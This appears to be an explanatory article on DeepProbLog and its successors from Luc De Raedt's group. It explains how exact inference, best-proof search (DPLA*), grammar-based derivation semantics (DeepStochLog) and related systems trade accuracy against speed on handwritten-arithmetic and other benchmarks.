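# Luc De Raedt's successors to DeepProbLog: approximate inference, DeepStochLog and DeepSeaProbLog

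## DeepProbLog and why exact inference is slow

DeepProbLog is a programming language that combines neural networks with logical rules and probabilities. Robin Manhaeve, Luc De Raedt and colleagues, most of them at KU Leuven in Belgium, introduced it in 2018. It belongs to neurosymbolic AI, a field that tries to combine neural networks' ability to learn with symbolic logic's ability to reason. A programmer writes rules for what is already known about a task, such as how addition works, and a neural network learns the perception, such as reading a handwritten digit, from examples. DeepProbLog computes its probabilities exactly, which takes too long on all but small problems. De Raedt's group published three successors between 2021 and 2023. Manhaeve led work on a search for the single best proof, and Thomas Winters and Giuseppe Marra led DeepStochLog, which builds on grammars. Both aim to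 be faster than DeepProbLog. Lennert De Smet led DeepSeaProbLog, which adds continuous quantities.

De Raedt, who works at KU Leuven and at Örebro University in Sweden, worked on combining logic with probability before he turned to neural networks. He co-created ProbLog, the 2007 language that DeepProbLog extends. He built on it because of a test he described in *From Statistical Relational AI to Neural Symbolic Computation*, an October 2022 talk. The test is that if a system truly integrates two things, each should be recoverable as a special case. He thinks most neurosymbolic systems fail it because they push the logic into the network. A common method turns the rules into a penalty applied during training whenever the network's outputs break them. After training, only the network is left, so nobody can reason with the rules any more.

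DeepProbLog passes the test by construction. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI = Neural + Logical + Probabilistic AI*, Manhaeve, Marra and colleagues (2022) point out that a DeepProbLog program without neural networks is a ProbLog program, a ProbLog program without probabilities is an ordinary logic program, and a program containing only one network is an ordinary classifier. They also argue that probability makes the integration easier because it gives training a clear target, which is to make the observed examples as probable as possible.

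In *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, a survey that De Raedt co-wrote, Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the penalty-based systems often scale much better, especially after training. DeepProbLog's users can change the rules after training without retraining the network, but the system has to do the logical reasoning every time it answers a question and for every training example.

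### Facts, rules and the neural predicate

A logic program consists of facts, which are statements taken as true, and rules of the form "this holds if those hold". For example, a program could have the rules "the alarm goes off if there is a burglary" and "the alarm goes off if there is an earthquake". A query is a statement to check against the program, such as "the alarm goes off". A proof consists of the facts and the chain of rule applications that establish the query. This query has two possible proofs, one using the burglary and one using the earthquake.

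ProbLog attaches probabilities to facts. Suppose a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake has probability 0.2, independently of each other, and the alarm goes off if either happens. Each combination of true and false facts is a possible world, and its weight is the product of the probabilities of those truth values. The world with only a burglary has weight 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, the world with only an earthquake 0.18, the world with both 0.02, and the world with neither 0.72. Under this possible-worlds semantics, the success probability of a query is the total weight of the worlds in which it holds, or equivalently the probability that at least one of its proofs holds. For the alarm, that is 0.08 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.28.

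DeepProbLog changes one thing: some of the probabilities come from a neural network. The standard example is a program that adds two handwritten digits, and it needs only two lines:

```
nn(classifier, [Image], D, [0,...,9]) :: digit(Image, D).
addition(A, B, Sum) :- digit(A, D1), digit(B, D2), Sum is D1 + D2.
```

The first line declares a neural predicate, a logical relation whose probabilities are the outputs of a network. Given an image, the classifier returns ten numbers that add up to 1, and DeepProbLog treats them as the probabilities of the ten facts "this image shows a 0", "this image shows a 1" and so on, exactly one of which is true. The second line is the rule for addition. The images A and B have the sum Sum if A shows some digit D1, B shows some digit D2, and D1 + D2 equals Sum. ProbLog's existing machinery works unchanged because it can treat the network's outputs like any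 other probabilities.

### From a query to a probability

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) works through a small case in which the first image shows a 0, the second shows a 1, and the query is whether they sum to 1.

DeepProbLog first finds all the proofs. There are two: either the first image is a 0 and the second a 1, or the first is a 1 and the second a 0. No other digits can add up to 1, so the system drops them. It then writes the proofs as one logical formula:

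(first is 0 AND second is 1) OR (first is 1 AND second is 0)

The third step is knowledge compilation, which rewrites the formula in a form that makes its probability quick to compute. In the rewritten formula, the two sides of every OR exclude each other, and the two sides of every AND have no facts in common. Probabilities of mutually exclusive events add, and probabilities of independent events multiply. So in the last step, the system can turn the formula into an arithmetic circuit by replacing each OR with an addition and each AND with a multiplication. The network's outputs go in at the bottom of the circuit, and the formula's probability comes out at the top.

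Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and gives the second image 0.2 of being a 0 and 0.6 of being a 1. (The rest of the probability sits on digits that cannot contribute.) The circuit computes

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50.

This is exact inference: the answer takes every proof into account.

### How an error on the sum trains the digit classifier

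Each training example consists of two images and their correct sum, without labels for the individual digits. The loss is the negative logarithm of the query's probability, so it is zero when the system gives the correct sum a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. The circuit contains only additions and multiplications, so it has a derivative with respect to each of its inputs. DeepProbLog computes these derivatives in the same pass as the probability, by carrying both a probability and its gradient through every node.

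In the example, the query's probability rises by 0.6 for each unit of probability added to "the first image is a 0", because that fact's probability is multiplied by 0.6. The other three derivatives are 0.8 for "the second is a 1", 0.2 for "the first is a 1" and 0.1 for "the second is a 0". The chain rule multiplies the derivative of the loss with respect to the query's probability by these numbers, and then by the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights.

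Training does not make all four of these readings more likely, even though all four derivatives are positive, because the ten outputs for an image must add up to 1 and an increase in one must be offset by decreases in others. The proof with 0 first and 1 second supplies 0.48 of the total 0.50, or 96 per cent. Working the derivatives through the network's final layer shows that the update pushes the first image's probability of being a 0 up from 0.8 towards 0.96, and of being a 1 down from 0.1 towards 0.04. In effect, the addition rule produces a soft label for each digit from the network's current predictions.

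This works well when data are scarce. With 3,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 92 per cent of the sums right, against 78 per cent for a conventional network that had to learn the addition as well. But when Manhaeve and colleagues replaced the written sum with a third image, the network learned to read every image as a 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. A strong enough penalty for always giving the same answer fixed this.

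### Two separate costs

*Approximate Inference for Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Manhaeve, Marra and De Raedt, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why exact inference is slow. The system has to find all the proofs, and then it has to compile them.

In the worst case, each extra digit multiplies the number of proofs by ten. The sum 1 has two digit pairs, but the sum 9 has ten, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0. With two-digit numbers, the sum 99 has 100 pairs, from 00 + 99 to 99 + 00. A four-digit problem such as 1720 + 2196 = 3916 has 3,917 pairs with the right total, only one of which matches the images. A system that lists proofs one at a time has to go through them for every training example.

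The second reason exact inference is slow is that proofs can overlap, meaning that they can be true together. In the alarm example, the burglary proof has probability 0.1 and the earthquake proof 0.2. Adding them gives 0.30, but the correct answer is 0.28, because the sum counts the world with both events twice. The error can be larger. If q follows from a and also from b, and a and b each have probability 0.5, adding gives 1, which would make q certain. But q fails whenever both a and b fail, which happens a quarter of the time, so P(q) is 0.75.

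With two proofs, subtracting the overlap corrects the double counting. With many proofs, there are overlaps of pairs, triples and so on, and the corrections soon outnumber the proofs. Compilation avoids double counting by splitting the formula into cases that exclude each other. For the alarm, it can produce "an earthquake, OR no earthquake AND a burglary", and the probabilities of these two cases can simply be added: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. However, Marra and colleagues note that the compiled formula can be exponentially larger than the original. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, so inference is slow when the circuit is very large.

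A better compiler would not remove the difficulty altogether. The underlying problem is weighted model counting, which takes a logical formula and a probability for each fact in it, and adds up the weights of all the worlds that make the formula true. Checking the worlds one by one is impractical for large formulas, because N true-or-false facts give 2 to the power N worlds, which is more than a billion for 30 facts. Weighted model counting is also #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard"), meaning it is at least as hard as every problem of counting a puzzle's solutions when any one solution is easy to check. Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution can be very hard, and counting the solutions is at least as hard. Nobody knows a method that stays fast on every weighted model counting problem.

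Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that computing the exact gradient for training is as hard as exact inference. If a fact x has probability p, the query's probability is p times its probability when x is true, plus (1 − p) times its probability when x is false. The derivative with respect to p is therefore the first conditional probability minus the second, and each is a weighted model count. They also showed that approximating the gradient to within a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard in general, so a method that is always fast cannot guarantee such an error bound on every problem.

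These statements describe the worst case, and many useful programs compile to small circuits. In handwritten addition, each image shows exactly one digit, so two different proofs always disagree about at least one image and can never both be true. Adding up the probabilities of the proofs would therefore give the right answer, but it is slow when there are many proofs. DeepProbLog still compiles the formula because it is a general language, and other programs do have overlapping proofs.

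Researchers outside the group agree. In *A-NeSI*, a paper on a rival approximate method, van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2023) write that DeepProbLog's exact inference takes exponential time and that this limits what such systems can do.

### The two benchmark tasks

Two tasks recur in the experiments on DeepProbLog's successors. The first, MNIST addition, extends the running example to longer numbers. The system sees two N-digit numbers, with each digit a separate image from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. It has to give their sum, which is the only label. In the 2021 version, Manhaeve and colleagues divided 60,000 images into 60,000/2N pairs of numbers, which makes 30,000 training examples for single digits but only 7,500 for four-digit numbers. As N grows, the system has fewer examples to learn from and many more proofs to consider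 for each. Scores also fall regardless of the inference method, because there are more digits to misread. A classifier that reads 99 per cent of digits correctly will read all eight digits of a four-digit problem correctly only about 92 per cent of the time.

The other task is handwritten formulas (HWF), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2020. Each example is a row of one to seven images showing digits and the operators +, −, × and ÷, and the label is the value of the whole expression. The network has to learn the operators as well as the digits, and the label narrows down the possible readings much less. A three-symbol formula with the value 6 could be 1 + 5, 2 × 3, 7 − 1 or 6 ÷ 1, among others. A seven-symbol formula with four digits and three operators has up to 10⁴ × 4³ = 640,000 possible readings, and an exact system has to find every one that gives the right value.

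## Approximate inference: searching for the best proof (2021)

DPLA* makes DeepProbLog faster by looking for only one proof of each query, the most likely one. Manhaeve and colleagues published it in 2021 as the first approximate inference method for DeepProbLog. DPLA* gives the explanation probability, which is the probability of the most likely proof on its own, instead of the success probability. In the example of two images that sum to 1, the explanation probability is 0.48 and the success probability is 0.50.

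Looking for one proof takes less work than exact inference, both in finding proofs and in compiling them. The search can stop as soon as it has the best proof, and a single proof needs no difficult compilation, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its facts.

How much probability this leaves out depends on the network. Once the network classifies digits accurately and confidently, the correct proof has almost all the probability, so the explanation probability nearly equals the success probability. Before training, the two can be far apart. If the network gives every digit a probability of 0.1, each of the 100 proofs that two two-digit numbers sum to 99 has a probability of 0.0001. The success probability is then 0.01, a hundred times the explanation probability.

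### How the search works

DPLA* adapts A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network, such as a road map. Here a route is a proof. A partial proof consists of the facts used so far and the goals still to be proved. Its distance from the start is the negative logarithm of the product of its facts' probabilities, so each new fact adds to the distance, and likely facts add little. A* adds a heuristic, an estimate of the distance left to a complete proof, and always extends the partial proof with the lowest total.

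In the simplest version, the heuristic is zero, and the search ranks partial proofs only by their negative log-probability, or score. To prove that the two images sum to 1, the search starts with the possible readings of the first image. A 0 has probability 0.8 and a score of −ln 0.8 = 0.22. A 1 has probability 0.1 and a score of 2.30, and each of the other digits scores at least as high. The search extends the 0, which has the lowest score, with the possible readings of the second image. Reading the second image as a 1 brings the score to −ln(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.73, which is now the lowest on the list, and completes the proof because 0 + 1 = 1. The search returns this proof, which has probability 0.48. It never extends the branch with a score of 2.30, which is safe to skip because further facts can only raise its score.

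A* always finds the best proof if its heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, and a heuristic of zero meets this condition. But a zero heuristic favours short partial proofs. One fact with probability 0.8 costs 0.22, while three facts with probability 0.9 together cost 0.32, so the search goes back to the single, less probable fact. This makes the search very slow when the network is untrained. If every digit has probability 0.1 and the program reads all six digits of a three-digit problem before checking the sum, the search must extend more than 100,000 partial proofs before it finishes one.

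The geometric-mean heuristic corrects for length by assuming that the remaining facts will be about as likely as the ones already used. When all complete proofs use the same number of facts, the search can compare the geometric means of the probabilities so far, and 0.9 ranks above 0.8. However, the heuristic can miss the best proof. Suppose the first image has probability 0.5 of being a 0 and 0.3 of being a 1, and the second has probabilities 0.6 and 0.3. The best proof that they sum to 1 reads them as 1 and 0, with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The search instead returns 0 and 1, with probability 0.15, because that proof's geometric mean of 0.39 is higher than the 0.3 of the unfinished alternative.

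A neural network can also learn the heuristic. Manhaeve and colleagues tried this on bags of 16 image pairs. Each bag is labelled with the sum of one pair, but the system is not told which pair. A label of 7 has 128 possible proofs, because each of the 16 pairs could add up to 7 in eight ways. Alongside the digit classifier, they trained a second network to estimate a pair's sum directly from its two images, so that the search could start with the pairs most likely to match the label. Errors in these estimates can misdirect the search, but they do not change the probability of the proof it finds. The digit classifier learned well only when the second network had some training on labelled sums beforehand, and it learned better when that network was more accurate.

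DPLA* works only for programs without negation, so it can't handle a rule such as "the alarm goes off if there is a burglary and nobody has switched it off". The search's cost function requires every proof to be a list of facts that must all be true, which is the case when a program has no negation.

### Learning from a proof that may be wrong

Using a single proof is riskier in training than in answering a query. In the running example, exact inference trained the network towards a 96 per cent probability that the first image is a 0 and 4 per cent that it is a 1. Training on the best proof alone pushes the probability of a 0 towards 100 per cent. That is a cleaner label if the proof is right, but an untrained network gives the search little basis for choosing the right proof. For a sum of 9, only one of the ten proofs matches the images. If the network assigns higher probabilities to the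 wrong digits, the search picks a wrong proof, training makes those digits more probable, and the search becomes more likely to pick them again.

As one remedy, Manhaeve and colleagues pre-trained the network on 16 labelled digits. They also suggest starting training with shorter numbers. Neither requires changing the program, because "this image shows a 6" is already a valid query.

The other remedy is an exploration bonus, an idea from reinforcement learning, which makes the search try digits that it has rarely selected. When it calculates the cost of a partial proof, it replaces each network probability P with

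P + U − P × U, where U = min(1, √(2 ln n / nⱼ)).

Here n is the number of times the search has selected any output of the network, and nⱼ is the number of times it has selected this digit. U shrinks as the search selects the digit more often. If the search has selected a digit 100 times out of 1,000, U is 0.37, and a probability of 0.1 counts as 0.43. If it has selected the digit only 10 times, U reaches its maximum of 1 and the search treats the digit as certain.

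### Accuracy and speed

Manhaeve and colleagues compared DPLA* with exact DeepProbLog and NeurASP on MNIST addition. NeurASP is also exact, but it uses neural predicates in a different kind of logic programming. The table gives the percentage of correct sums, as the mean and standard deviation of five runs. A dash means the method could not handle numbers of that length.

| Length | DeepProbLog (exact) | NeurASP (exact) | DPLA* | DPLA*, 16 labelled digits | DPLA*, exploration bonus |
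|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 97.2 ± 0.5 | 97.3 ± 0.3 | 88.9 ± 14.8 | 95.8 ± 0.4 | 96.7 ± 0.2 |
| N = 2 | 95.2 ± 1.7 | 93.9 ± 0.7 | 83.6 ± 23.7 | 93.7 ± 0.2 | 93.4 ± 0.7 |
| N = 3 | – | – | 77.4 ± 33.3 | 88.9 ± 1.6 | – |

The large deviations for plain DPLA* come from runs that never learned to read the digits. At N = 3, for example, four runs at 92 per cent and one at 18 would produce the figures in the table. Both remedies made training reliable, but the exploration bonus made the search go through too many proofs early in training to handle three-digit numbers. DPLA* therefore extended DeepProbLog's range by one digit, but it needed some labelled digits to do so reliably, which exact inference does not.

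The results on handwritten formulas are stronger. The researchers compared DPLA* with NGS, which Li and colleagues built for this task. When a formula gives the wrong value, NGS uses a purpose-built procedure to correct the network's reading of the symbols. The researchers trained and tested on each formula length separately and did not pre-train DPLA*.

| Length | DeepProbLog (exact) | DPLA* | NGS |
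|---|---|---|---|
| 1 symbol | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 90.9 ± 0.2 | 90.2 ± 1.6 |
| 3 symbols | 85.6 ± 1.1 | 81.1 ± 2.4 | 85.7 ± 1.0 |
| 5 symbols | – | 89.0 ± 0.8 | 91.7 ± 1.3 |
| 7 symbols | – | 94.8 ± 0.5 | 20.4 ± 37.2 |

Exact inference worked only up to three symbols, while DPLA* handled every length in the dataset. DPLA* was a few points behind NGS at three and five symbols but far ahead at seven, where some NGS runs failed to learn.

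A third task, CLUTRR, uses short texts about families. The system has to infer a relationship that the text does not state, such as that one person is another's aunt, by chaining those it does state. The program contains the rules of kinship, and the networks learn to extract relationships from sentences. After training on chains of two to four relationships, DPLA* performed about as well as exact inference on chains of up to ten.

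Manhaeve and colleagues claim a speed-up of two to three orders of magnitude "in some cases". They compared the time needed to find one proof with the time needed to find all of them, on numbers of one to five digits. DPLA* became faster as the network became more accurate, and the geometric-mean heuristic helped most when accuracy was low.

Later measurements by other groups are less favourable to DPLA*. Van Krieken and colleagues found that exact DeepProbLog's time per input grew about a hundredfold with each extra digit, and they describe DPLA* as "not far behind". In *DPNL* (2026), Valentin, Genevès and colleagues measured the reasoning time per example during training, including the early phase, when the search is slowest. On two-digit numbers, DPLA* took 0.026 seconds and exact DeepProbLog took 0.48. With three digits, DPLA* took 0.12 seconds and DeepProbLog did not finish within the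 24-hour limit. With four digits, DPLA* did not finish either.

### What came after DPLA*

De Raedt's group later examined how much accuracy such approximations lose. Maene and colleagues proved that approximating the training gradient is hard in general but becomes easy once one solution has most of the probability. On four-digit addition, gradients estimated by random sampling were useless for about the first 700 training steps and then became accurate. But on large problems, the network may have to get almost everything right before the estimates become accurate.

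They also compared several approximations with the exact gradient at the start of training, where a score of 1 means that the approximate gradient points in exactly the right direction. On a set of logical rules for self-driving cars, the most likely solution alone scored 0.61, and 100 solutions chosen to cover as much probability as possible scored 0.69. A fuzzy-logic formula that treats the rules as independent needs much less computation and scored 0.92. On harder formulas, both methods that search for the best solutions exceeded the five-minute limit at least once. Searching for the best solutions can therefore be slow and still give a poor training signal. However, none of the fast approximations could reliably find good solutions to 33 formulas that exact solvers handle easily, even with 90 per cent of the variables set correctly at the start.

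Two other approximate methods handled much longer numbers on MNIST addition. A-NeSI, by van Krieken and colleagues, avoids searching for proofs by training a second neural network to predict the result of the reasoning. It needs no extra data, because the program can generate examples by making up digit probabilities, drawing digits from them and adding the digits. On 15-digit numbers it was about 76 per cent accurate, roughly what a digit classifier with 99 per cent accuracy would achieve. Verreet, De Smet and colleagues (2024) object in *EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN* that keeping only the best proofs can reinforce a network's mistakes. Their method, EXAL, draws a varied random sample of the digit readings that give the right answer, and weights each by the probability the network gives it. The error has a known bound and disappears as the sample grows to include every valid reading. On 15-digit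 numbers EXAL scored 73 per cent after 3.3 hours of training, against 76 per cent after 33 hours for A-NeSI.

Meanwhile, exact inference became much faster. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) arranged arithmetic circuits in layers so that a graphics processor can evaluate many nodes at once. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) used KLay in a new implementation of DeepProbLog. For three-digit addition, the time per query fell from 0.13 seconds to 0.00015, not counting the one-off compilation. Accuracy was 94 per cent with three digits and 92 per cent with four, so exact inference now handled longer numbers than DPLA* had, and more accurately. The number of proofs still grows with each digit, and the fourth made each query about 350 times slower. Rewriting the program to add column by column and carry allowed ten-digit addition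 with 85 per cent accuracy, but many problems have no such repeating structure.

*On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) tested DPNL, which Valentin and colleagues at Grenoble describe in their 2026 paper. DPNL also explores partial readings step by step, but it keeps track of what it has left out. At each step, a procedure checks whether the digits fixed so far already guarantee the required sum or rule it out. DPNL then counts all the readings with those digits if the sum is guaranteed, or discards them if it is ruled out, without exploring them one by one. In the running example, suppose DPNL has found the proof with probability 0.48 and ruled out all other readings except those in which the first image is a 1, which have a total probability of 0.10. The answer must then lie between 0.48 and 0.58. DPLA* would stop at the same point and return 0.48,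 with no indication of how far off it might be.

DPNL gives an exact answer if it runs to the end. In a short training run on four-digit numbers, the exact version scored 83.2 per cent and took 6.1 seconds per example, while stopping early gave 82.7 per cent in 0.27 seconds. With eight digits, only the DPNL version with a time limit finished, scoring 72 ± 26 per cent. A-NeSI scored about 70 per cent on the same task and was more than 50 times faster, but it gives no bound on its error.

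## DeepStochLog: neural networks inside stochastic grammars (2022)

DeepStochLog avoids knowledge compilation by assigning probabilities to the choices between rules during a proof, whereas DeepProbLog assigns them to facts, such as "this image shows a 3". This derivation semantics comes from stochastic grammars, which assign probabilities to the possible ways of building a sentence. In *DeepStochLog*, Winters, Marra and colleagues (2022) put neural networks inside such grammars and concluded that the result scales "much better" than languages like DeepProbLog.

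### From a grammar to a neural rule

A grammar is a set of rules for building sequences of symbols. This one builds sums of single digits, such as 2 + 0:

```
0.5 :: Expr  --> Digit
0.5 :: Expr  --> Expr, [+], Digit
0.1 :: Digit --> [0]    ...    0.1 :: Digit --> [9]
```

The arrow means "may become". An expression may become a digit, or a shorter expression followed by a plus sign and a digit. The number in front of each rule is the probability of choosing it, so the probabilities of the rules for one symbol add up to 1. Building 2 + 0 takes four choices: the second rule (0.5), the first rule for the expression that remains (0.5), and the digits 2 and 0 (0.1 each). This series of choices is called a derivation, and its probability is the product of the four probabilities, 0.0025.

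The grammar describes what a sum looks like but not what it equals. Logical arguments add the value:

```
0.5 :: expr(V) --> digit(V)
0.5 :: expr(V) --> expr(V1), [+], digit(V2), {V is V1 + V2}
```

The part in braces is ordinary logic-program code, and the derivation fails if that code fails. A successful derivation is a proof, so a query for expr(2) has a proof only when the digits add up to 2.

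The last step is the neural rule, which replaces the ten fixed probabilities of 0.1 with the outputs of a classifier. The program for adding two handwritten digits then looks much like DeepProbLog's:

```
nn(classifier, [Image], [D], [digit]) :: number(D) --> [Image].
addition(Sum) --> number(D1), number(D2), {Sum is D1 + D2}.
```

For each image, the first line stands for ten grammar rules, one per digit, weighted by the network's outputs. In the running example of two images whose digits sum to 1, the successful derivations have probabilities 0.8 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.2. These add up to a query probability of 0.50, the same as in DeepProbLog.

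Rules can also produce an empty sequence and take the images as arguments instead. This lets programmers write general logic programs that don't involve sequences.

### Why derivations simply add

The two systems give the same probability in this example because every derivation labels each image exactly once. Their results can differ when a query can be proved in more than one way. Suppose again that q follows from a and also from b, and that a and b are each true with probability 0.5. DeepProbLog gives q a probability of 0.75. In DeepStochLog, q has two rules, whose weights must add up to 1. If each rule has weight 0.5, the probability of q is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

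No correction for overlap is necessary, because a derivation that uses the rule for a cannot also use the rule for b. But 0.5 is the probability that a prover succeeds if it picks one rule at random and sticks to it, so it does not approximate 0.75, the probability that q is true. In the alarm example, two rules of weight 0.5 would give 0.15 instead of 0.28. To get 0.28, a programmer would have to write a single rule that first determines whether there is a burglary and whether there is an earthquake, then checks that at least one of them happened.

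Because derivations exclude each other, DeepStochLog can turn its record of the proof search directly into an arithmetic circuit. The circuit multiplies the probabilities of steps within a derivation and adds those of alternatives. Taking the maximum of the alternatives instead of adding them gives the most likely derivation. Training works as in DeepProbLog.

### Lost probability

In an ordinary stochastic grammar, some rule always applies. With logical arguments, a derivation can reach a dead end, and its probability is lost. The program for longer numbers shows how much this can matter:

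```
0.5 :: multi_addition(Sum, 1) --> addition(Sum).
0.5 :: multi_addition(Sum, Len) --> {Len > 1, Rest is Len - 1},
         addition(Left), multi_addition(Right, Rest),
         {Sum is Left * 10**Rest + Right}.
```

The first rule handles the last place. The second adds the two leftmost digits and then deals with the remaining places. For two-digit numbers, only the second rule followed by the first works. Each has a weight of 0.5, so even with a perfect classifier, the correct sum has a probability of only 0.25. For four-digit numbers, the probability is 0.0625.

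For numbers of a fixed length, this does little harm. The factor of 0.25 applies to every possible answer, so the ranking stays the same, and it only adds a constant to the logarithmic loss, which leaves the gradient unchanged. But 0.25 is not the system's confidence in its answer, and it isn't comparable with the figure for a four-digit sum. Winters and colleagues acknowledge the lost probability mass, but leave the probabilities unnormalised because normalising takes a lot of computation and users often want only the most likely derivation.

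### Tabling

Tabling stores the answers to subgoals so that the system proves each one only once. For example, 57 pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 56, from 00 + 56 to 56 + 00. The program above adds the tens and the units separately, so either the tens add up to 5 and the units to 6, or the tens add up to 4 and the units to 16. Six pairs of digits add up to 5, seven to 6, five to 4 and three to 16. The circuit adds up the alternatives for each place before it multiplies, so it needs only 21 digit pairs (6 + 7 + 5 + 3) to cover all 57 number pairs (6 × 7 + 5 × 3).

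Winters and colleagues measured the effect of tabling on handwritten formulas by timing the search for every value that a formula of a given length could have. At three symbols, tabling made no useful difference. At nine, it cut the search from 1,494 seconds to 132. At eleven, the search took 1,996 seconds with tabling and did not finish without it.

Tabling helps here because many readings share a value. A seven-symbol formula has up to 640,000 readings but only 10,386 different values. The number of values still grows quickly, to 68,298 at nine symbols and 416,517 at eleven, so tabling slows the growth in search time but doesn't stop it. During training, DeepStochLog stores the finished circuits and reuses them with new images, so it doesn't have to repeat the search for every example.

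### Accuracy and speed

The table shows DeepStochLog's accuracy on MNIST addition and the time each system took to compute the probability of a query, averaged over 100 queries. Winters and colleagues reported a timeout if any of five runs took more than an hour.

| | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStochLog, accuracy (%) | 97.9 | 96.4 | 94.5 | 92.7 |
| DeepStochLog, time (ms) | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
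| DeepProbLog, time (ms) | 13.5 | 36.0 | 199.7 | timeout |
| NeurASP, time (ms) | 9.2 | 85.7 | 158.2 | timeout |

DeepStochLog learned four-digit addition without any labelled digits, whereas DPLA* had reached only three digits. Its accuracy of 92.7 per cent is about how often a classifier with 99 per cent accuracy per digit would get all eight digits right, so the longer numbers did not make the network noticeably worse at recognising digits.

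Winters and colleagues describe DeepStochLog as "several orders of magnitude faster" than systems with possible-worlds semantics. It was about 10 times faster than DeepProbLog with one digit, 16 times with two and 50 times with three, which is between one and two orders of magnitude. The gap may be far larger with four digits, but DeepProbLog timed out, so the ratio is unknown.

Even a factor of 50 can decide whether training is practical. Winters and colleagues made 25 passes through the 10,000 training examples for three-digit numbers. The reasoning takes about 17 minutes in total at 4 milliseconds per query, but 14 hours at 200 milliseconds.

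On handwritten formulas of one, three, five and seven symbols, DeepStochLog scored 90.8, 86.3, 92.1 and 94.8 per cent. It led DPLA* by about five points at three symbols and three points at five, and was level with it at one and seven. DeepStochLog considered every derivation, so it did not depend on an untrained network to pick the right one.

The two systems were closer in accuracy on the remaining tasks. On arithmetic problems written in English, DeepStochLog scored 94.8 per cent and DeepProbLog 94.2. Another task was to recognise rows of images in which three symbols appear equally often, each in a single block. DeepProbLog was slightly more accurate on rows of up to 12 images (99.8 per cent against 99.4), but only DeepStochLog could train on rows of up to 18.

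Winters and colleagues also tested DeepStochLog on Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers and 5,429 citations, where the task is to predict each paper's topic from a small number of labelled papers. DeepProbLog timed out. DeepStochLog scored 69.4 per cent, just ahead of a simple method that spreads labels along citations (68.0) but well behind a graph convolutional network (81.5), a neural network designed for such data. Winters and colleagues point out that the graph network, unlike their classifier, also receives information about the content of neighbouring papers.

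### Where the speed comes from

DeepStochLog differs from DeepProbLog in its semantics, its use of tabling and how its addition program is written, and the timing experiment does not separate their effects. In their 2021 preprint, Winters and colleagues listed tabling as the first advantage and the semantics as the second. In the published version, they attributed the speed gap to the semantics and called tabling "another speedup".

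DeepStochLog's semantics can explain only part of its speed advantage on the addition task. Proofs in handwritten addition never overlap, so adding up their probabilities would be correct under possible-worlds semantics too. DeepStochLog saves the time that DeepProbLog spends on compiling, but the reduction from 57 number pairs to 21 digit pairs depends on a program that adds place by place. The standard DeepProbLog program, which Manhaeve and colleagues published in 2019, works out both whole numbers before adding them, so it has no results for individual places to store. Systems with possible-worlds semantics can use place-by-place programs too. Derkinderen and colleagues describe a newer encoding of the task that exploits the repeating structure of addition by adding column by column with carries.

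Two comparisons from 2026 also suggest that the semantics is not decisive for addition. *NeSyCat Torch* (2026) describes a system that keeps DeepProbLog's semantics but runs faster by organising the computation for graphics processors. In its comparison, DeepStochLog was the most accurate of the older systems, but only marginally more accurate than the new one. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) reports training times for a task in which the label is the remainder when the sum of two digit images is divided by a fixed number. With 100 examples, DeepStochLog took 6.7 seconds, DeepProbLog about 15 and NeurASP less than 2, even though NeurASP uses possible worlds. With more examples, DeepProbLog and NeurASP got better at reading the digits, but DeepStochLog did not.

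Cora is a better case for the semantics. In the program, a paper has a topic if the classifier assigns it that topic or if a paper linked to it by a citation has the topic. Under possible-worlds semantics, many routes through the citation network can be true at once, and their overlaps make inference very hard. DeepStochLog instead takes a random walk. Half the time it classifies the current paper, and half the time it moves to a linked one. The result is roughly an average of the classifier's outputs over the neighbourhood, with more distant papers counting for less. This average is easy to compute and a sensible way to guess a topic, but it is not the probability that at least one route holds.

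A fair test would run both semantics on the same engine with equivalent programs. De Raedt's group has since built a shared system, *DeepLog* (Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues, 2026), that could make this easier by compiling different neurosymbolic languages into optimised arithmetic circuits.

### DeepProofLog: a network for every proof step

*DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025), which De Raedt and Marra co-authored, extends DeepStochLog's approach. It keeps the derivation semantics but uses a neural network to score every step of a proof.

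A neural rule in DeepStochLog chooses from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. This is awkward for a question like "which countries border Italy?", because the possible answers change when the question is about Japan. DeepProofLog first finds the possible steps. Its network then represents the current goal, meaning everything that remains to be proved, as a list of numbers, and does the same for the goal that each step would lead to. Each step's score is the scalar product of the two lists, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The choice can therefore depend on the whole goal, whereas DeepStochLog's network receives only the image or other input in the current rule.

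Jiao and colleagues showed that this kind of proving is a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning. The state is the current goal, and an action is the choice of a rule. Completing a proof gives a reward of +1 if the query is true and −1 if it is false, and all other steps give a reward of 0. The expected reward for a true query equals its probability under the derivation semantics, so maximising the reward makes true queries more probable and false ones less probable. The system also needs an action for giving up, because otherwise it could not give a false query a low probability when only one rule applies.

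There are two ways to train the system. If the number of different goals is manageable, dynamic programming calculates the exact value of each goal once and reuses it, much as tabling does. Otherwise, reinforcement learning samples proofs and makes the steps in rewarded proofs more likely.

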